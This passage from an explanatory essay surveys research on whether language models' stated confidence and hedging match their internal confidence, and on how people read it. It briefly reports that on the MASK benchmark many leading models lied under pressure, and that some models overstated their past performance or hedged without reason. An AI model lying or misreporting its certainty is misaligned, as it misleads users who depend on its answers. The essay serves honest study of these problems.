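On ARC, the certificates mostly reflect accuracy, because the two models could answer nearly every question and stay within the limit. Confidence made a real difference only on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B reduced its error rate by about a third but had to defer more than half the questions. Luck also affects which models get certificates. Gemma3-12B was slightly more accurate on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B but got no certificate.

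A certificate is also valid only for the kind of questions in the sample. Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA for five models. With their original confidence figures, all five exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong. Someone who learns from science questions that a model's "90%" is reliable may be badly misled when asking about common misconceptions.

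### How people read a model's confidence

Most people have no track record or certificate to consult, so they judge an answer by how it sounds. To test how well this works, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 participants to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

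Participants trusted an answer least when the explanation said "I am not sure" and most when it said "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected explanations whose stated confidence matched the model's token probability, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

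Better estimates did not lead to better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the tone matched the model's confidence. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People can take a hedge as a warning, but they need another source of knowledge to do better than the model.

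Readers treat a hedge as a reason to doubt the answer. This is sensible when all the answers come from one model, but when readers compare a hedging strong model with a confident weak one, it leads them to underrate the strong model and trust the weak one more.

People learn from each other to judge an answer by how confident the speaker seems. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer says that a furrowed brow or a slow reply shows that a person is unsure, whereas a chatbot gives fewer such cues. He and his colleagues asked chatbots to identify hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. Trent Cash, the study's lead author, suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is and treating low confidence as a warning, but Gemini's estimate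 shows that high confidence is not much reassurance.

An AI's confident answer can also affect whether people answer a question at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the study's AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some participants could see the model's advice, and all of them could decline to answer.

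In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI advice to 9.2% with it. People with the advice gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the advice.

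When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got more questions right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without the AI. The AI reduced how often people declined just as much when its advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

People's accuracy dropped because the advice was, by design, almost always wrong. An accurate model would have raised their scores. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not compare confident advice with hedged advice. Their results show how readily people stop answering "I don't know" once an answer is available, but not how many would still have answered that way if the advice had been hedged.

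## Whether hedging shows honesty

Whether a hedged reply is more honest than a flat one depends on how sure the model was, though the hedged reply can sound more honest either way. Honesty here means saying what one believes, with as much certainty as one has. Calibration is a separate property, which measures whether a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct, so a model can have either one without the other.

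### Four replies about Australia's capital

Suppose we could measure a model's internal confidence directly and knew how certain its wording sounded to a reader. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Internal confidence | Reply | Confidence the wording conveys | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and wrong | 95% | "The capital is Sydney." | 95% | 0 |
| Unsure but flat | 55% | "The capital is Canberra." | 95% | 40 points |
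| Sure but hedging | 98% | "It might be Canberra, but please check." | 60% | 38 points |
| Unsure and hedging | 70% | "It's probably Canberra." | 70% | 0 |

A model that is sure Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong but not dishonest when it says so confidently, because its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. If it often made such mistakes, it would be badly calibrated. Many of the confident wrong answers from weak models could be honest mistakes like this one.

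A model that is only 55% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital, but says so without hedging, would still be marked correct on an accuracy test. Its wording is unfaithful to its confidence, however, because it omits uncertainty that the reader would want to know about. The model might well be wrong on the next question it answers in the same tone.

A model that hedges when it is 98% sure sounds modest, but it misreports its confidence as badly as one that answers flatly when it is unsure. A person might hedge this way to avoid blame. A model might do it because its training rewarded disclaimers, and we can't tell from the mismatch alone which motive, if any, it had. We can't tell from a flat answer either, since training can reward confident wording whether or not it is warranted. Calling either reply dishonest, rather than unfaithful, requires some evidence that the model was aiming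 to mislead.

Only the last model's hedge accurately reflects its confidence. The hedge would have been equally faithful if the model had been 70% sure of Sydney and replied "It's probably Sydney."

### What counts as a model's belief

Nobody can directly observe the internal confidence in that table. To say that a model has a belief, one has to assume that it has a fairly stable internal state about the question that persists when the question is reworded, and that this state affects more than a single sentence, for example both the answer and the decision to decline. Neither assumption requires consciousness. But if a model's answer changes every time someone rephrases the question, the model may have no belief to misreport.

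To judge whether hedging is honest, researchers need an indirect measure of the model's internal confidence. They use agreement among repeated answers, token probability, or patterns in the model's internal activity, but each can mislead. A model that answers "Sydney" all 20 times it is asked for the capital of Australia counts as fully confident by the agreement measure, though its only grounds may be that the mistake appeared many times in its training text. When a model's stated confidence doesn't match the measure, the measure may be wrong.

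### Whether wording matches internal confidence

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva set out the main measure of faithfulness in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* A reply may contain several claims. For each claim $A$, they estimate its decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, which is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, and the model's internal confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$. For a reply with $n$ claims,

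$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\big|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\big|$$

so needless hedging costs as much as missing hedging. For internal confidence, they asked each question 20 more times and took the share of answers that did not contradict the original one.

Yona and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. The researchers averaged faithfulness over ten levels of internal confidence, giving each level equal weight. A model that always answers without hedging gets 0.5 on this score, and the models got between 0.52 and 0.57. When instructed to hedge if unsure, the models scored at most 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one of the two sets.

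That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$, whatever its confidence. If its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This equals 0.5 when $d$ is 1, 0.59 when $d$ is 0.9, 0.70 when $d$ is about 0.72, and 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. A model could therefore score well above 0.5 by adding the same "probably" to every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models and interprets them as weak alignment between words and confidence. These scores are equally consistent with a little indiscriminate hedging and no alignment at all.

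Measuring the correlation between wording and confidence avoids this problem, because hedging every answer equally cannot produce a correlation. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation in the best cases they plotted. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when they were not asked to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset. Across datasets, the correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

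*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* examined numerical confidence ratings, rather than wording, in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, and a correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

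Instruction tuning did not clearly help. The tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation than the base models (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference could be due to chance. Their two kinds of confidence were further apart than the base models', and their stated scores had a higher expected calibration error (0.287 against 0.191).

However, a low correlation between a model's probabilities and its stated scores does not always mean the scores are unfaithful. If a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 100% and a rating of 9 or 10, the two measures agree but vary too little to correlate strongly. The stated score is then useless for picking out doubtful answers, but it still matches the probability. The researchers found this kind of clustering in many of the tuned models.

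Changes in stated confidence caused by a prompt's tone are harder to justify. When the researchers put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, the models stated higher confidence, and that confidence was less closely related to token probability. Telling the models to state confidence that reflected their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

### How the choice of internal signal changes the result

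Kim and Kang showed that token probability depends on the text before the answer, which complicates using it as a standard for judging a model's words, even though it comes from the process that produced the answer. That text can also change whether token probability or stated confidence is the better signal. For one fixed set of answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had an AUROC of 0.568 when they measured it after the bare question and 0.757 when they measured it after the original prompt.

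Stated confidence was ahead by 0.134 in one context and behind by 0.055 in the other. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, which signal was better changed between contexts, and the change was larger than the statistical uncertainty. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. Researchers who report that a model "knows" more than it states should say where they measured what it knows.

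In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models about 2,500 American medical licensing questions. They compared how well stated confidence and token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers on the same replies. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.7, and token probability had one of about 0.7 to 0.87. Token probability was better for every model, by 0.14 to 0.26.

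They measured the token probability under the prompt that had produced the answer, and Kim and Kang's experiments found that this context favoured token probability. But the margins were much larger than 0.055, and the exam answers were single letters. When Kim and Kang switched to multiple-choice answers, the context changed the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it.

GPT-4o's token probabilities would have helped a doctor spot wrong answers better than its stated confidence. When the token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of answers were right, compared with 66% below it. For stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. Stated confidence therefore conveyed only part of the information in the model about its likely mistakes.

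Miao (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, read an estimate of accuracy from each model's internal activity, then altered that activity so that the model's stated confidence would match the estimate. This substantially improved calibration in every model tested, which suggests that the models had a usable estimate that their stated confidence did not normally reflect.

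### Whether stated confidence is only more text

One could object that a model's stated confidence cannot be honest or dishonest because it doesn't report anything. A model produces "I'm 90% sure" the same way it produces a recipe, by choosing likely tokens, and people who sound sure often write "90%".

What matters, though, is whether the figure depends on a state that also affects what the model does, and the way the model produces the figure does not settle that. The results on praise and criticism support the objection, and so do some of Kim and Kang's other tests. When they gave models answers to rate, a correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than another model's plausible wrong answer. Rewriting a correct answer from a less common form into its standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

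The best reply comes from an experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no indication that another decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know."

Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice. Token probability did not predict the choice better than it predicted correctness.

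By itself, that result does not show that a model's confidence reflects anything besides evidence about the answer. Suppose a model bases its confidence only on such evidence. It states 90% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 30 are right. If it withholds every answer rated 60%, its confidence predicts which answers it withholds perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because 10 of the confident answers are wrong and 30 of the doubtful ones are right.

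To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence the part it shared with token probability. In the four models that answered without reasoning at length, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This method depends on token probability capturing most of a model's evidence about its answer. That is less certain in the four reasoning models, where stated confidence was often a better guide to correctness than token probability.

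Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it answered, before it was asked whether to withhold the answer. A simple classifier using this activity predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers.

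The confidence figure is text, but in these models it is connected to a state that guides behaviour. That state seems to be more a readiness to stand behind the answer than an estimate of its truth. A person who says "I'm sure" and then acts on it is being sincere, even if they turn out to be wrong. The same may be true of these models, but the prompt asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and readers will take the figure that way.

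Smaller models do not reliably pass even this test of consistency. In the betting experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models was almost unrelated to the bets they accepted.

### How sure a model must be before it answers

Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiments are also relevant to honesty, because refusing to answer can look like candour. As they did with GPT-4o, the researchers used rescaled token probability to estimate how confident each model had to be before it would answer.

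| Model | Confidence at which it declined half the time | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.6% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | about 77% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

At 60% confidence, Gemma would usually answer and the other two would usually decline, so Gemma gave far more wrong answers. But it did not misreport anything by answering, because the prompt allowed only an option number and Gemma had no way to add "probably". Gemma's threshold of 38.6% reflects how it trades off mistakes against missed answers. A person with the same threshold could be honest if they were free to mention their doubts.

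In a further experiment, the researchers told the models how much confidence to require before answering. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction exactly would answer whenever the required level was below 80% and decline whenever it was above. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek-V3 switched from answering to declining when the required level reached about 76%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. If the instructions required 60%, GPT-4o would therefore decline more often than not, even when it was 80% sure.

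This resembles the model that is sure of Canberra and hedges anyway. But declining here meant asking an all-knowing adviser without penalty, so it made sense for GPT-4o to use the option freely. Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the instructions. The original version had little effect, and the researchers chose the most effective of 20 rewordings.

### Whether more capable models are more honest

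If stronger models were more honest about their uncertainty, faithfulness should rise with size within a model family. Liu and colleagues published the figures needed to check this for instruction-tuned models, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Family and sizes | Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | Faithfulness, best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 1.5B → 7B → 72B | 0.54 → 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.61 → 0.62 |
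| Llama 3.1: 8B → 70B | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| OLMo 2: 7B → 13B | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Tulu 3: 8B → 70B | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.50 |

Making Qwen2.5 nearly fifty times larger added at most 0.03. The 30-model study found a similar pattern for stated scores. Their correlation with token probability tended to rise with size in base models, but it stayed level or fell in instruction-tuned models, the kind people talk to.

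The medical exam results suggest why. Each cell in the next table gives the weaker model's AUROC, then the stronger model's.

| Models | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.73 → 0.84 |
| Phi-3 Mini → Medium | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 27B | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.87 |

The internal signal improved in every pair. In Llama 3.1 it improved a great deal while stated confidence barely changed, so the larger model had more information about its own mistakes but conveyed hardly any more of it. GPT-4o conveyed more than GPT-4 did. A better internal signal gives a model more to be honest about, but whether its stated confidence also becomes more informative seems to depend on how its developers trained it. These models all date from 2023 to 2025, and the newest models could differ.

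Calibration scores are a poor substitute for measures of honesty, partly because some improve almost automatically as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They found that the Brier score followed capability closely, while a purer measure of calibration error did so much less. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, and even expected calibration error can fall just because a model gets more answers right.

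The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first uses a neutral question to establish what a model takes to be true, then gives the model a reason to assert something else. A statement that contradicts the model's neutral answer counts as a lie, and a neutral answer that is factually wrong counts as an error. Larger models made fewer errors but were not more honest, and many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure.

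MASK tests what a model asserts, not how confidently it asserts it. It would rightly count a model as honest for saying that Sydney is Australia's capital if the model believes that, but it would also count a model as honest for answering Canberra without a hedge when it is only 55% confident. A model could therefore do well on MASK and still give every answer in the same confident tone. A model whose hedges match its confidence on trivia might also lie when its instructions give it a reason to.

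### What a reader can infer from a hedge

A reader cannot tell from a single hedged reply whether the model was unsure, because the wording does not show the model's internal confidence. Two of the four cases at the start of this section involve a hedge, and the hedge matches the model's confidence in only one of them.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives some indication of whether its hedging is honest. If it is asked for Australia's capital in ten new conversations and answers "Canberra" with a hedge every time, the hedge is probably a habit. If it names three different cities and states each one flatly, it is uncertain and its wording doesn't show it. The most encouraging result would be firm wording where its answers agree and hedges where they vary, though this would only show that the wording matches the model's consistency.

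Honesty arguably requires more than matching one's words to one's inner certainty. A doctor might feel 97% sure of her diagnoses but know that only 70% of them turn out right. If she tells patients she is 97% sure, her words match her feeling, but she leaves out something she knows and they need. Telling them 70% would be more honest. On this view, calibrated hedging is part of honesty, because an honest speaker takes care not to claim more certainty than their record supports.

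The same argument can apply to a model trained to state 70% confidence where its token probability is 97%. The faithfulness formula would penalise the 27-point mismatch. But if the model has learned how often it is right on such questions, the token probability is only part of what it "takes to be true". The 70% figure may express that better, and it would certainly be more useful to readers.

The argument has a limit, because a developer could reach the same 70% by adding a fixed correction to the model's output or by having it attach "probably" to everything. The figures might then be accurate on average, but they would not reflect any judgement by the model about the particular question, so most of the credit for honesty would belong to the developer.

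Liu and colleagues treat faithfulness and factual calibration as separate and equally important aims. They also tested a prompt meant to improve factual calibration by having a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before judging its confidence. With this prompt, faithfulness fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29 across four models and four datasets. The size of the fall is hard to interpret, because even a model that never hedged should score 0.5 if its answers covered every level of confidence. Some levels may have had few answers or none. Still, the result is a reason for developers to test both properties whenever they train or prompt a model to hedge, since improving one may not improve the other.
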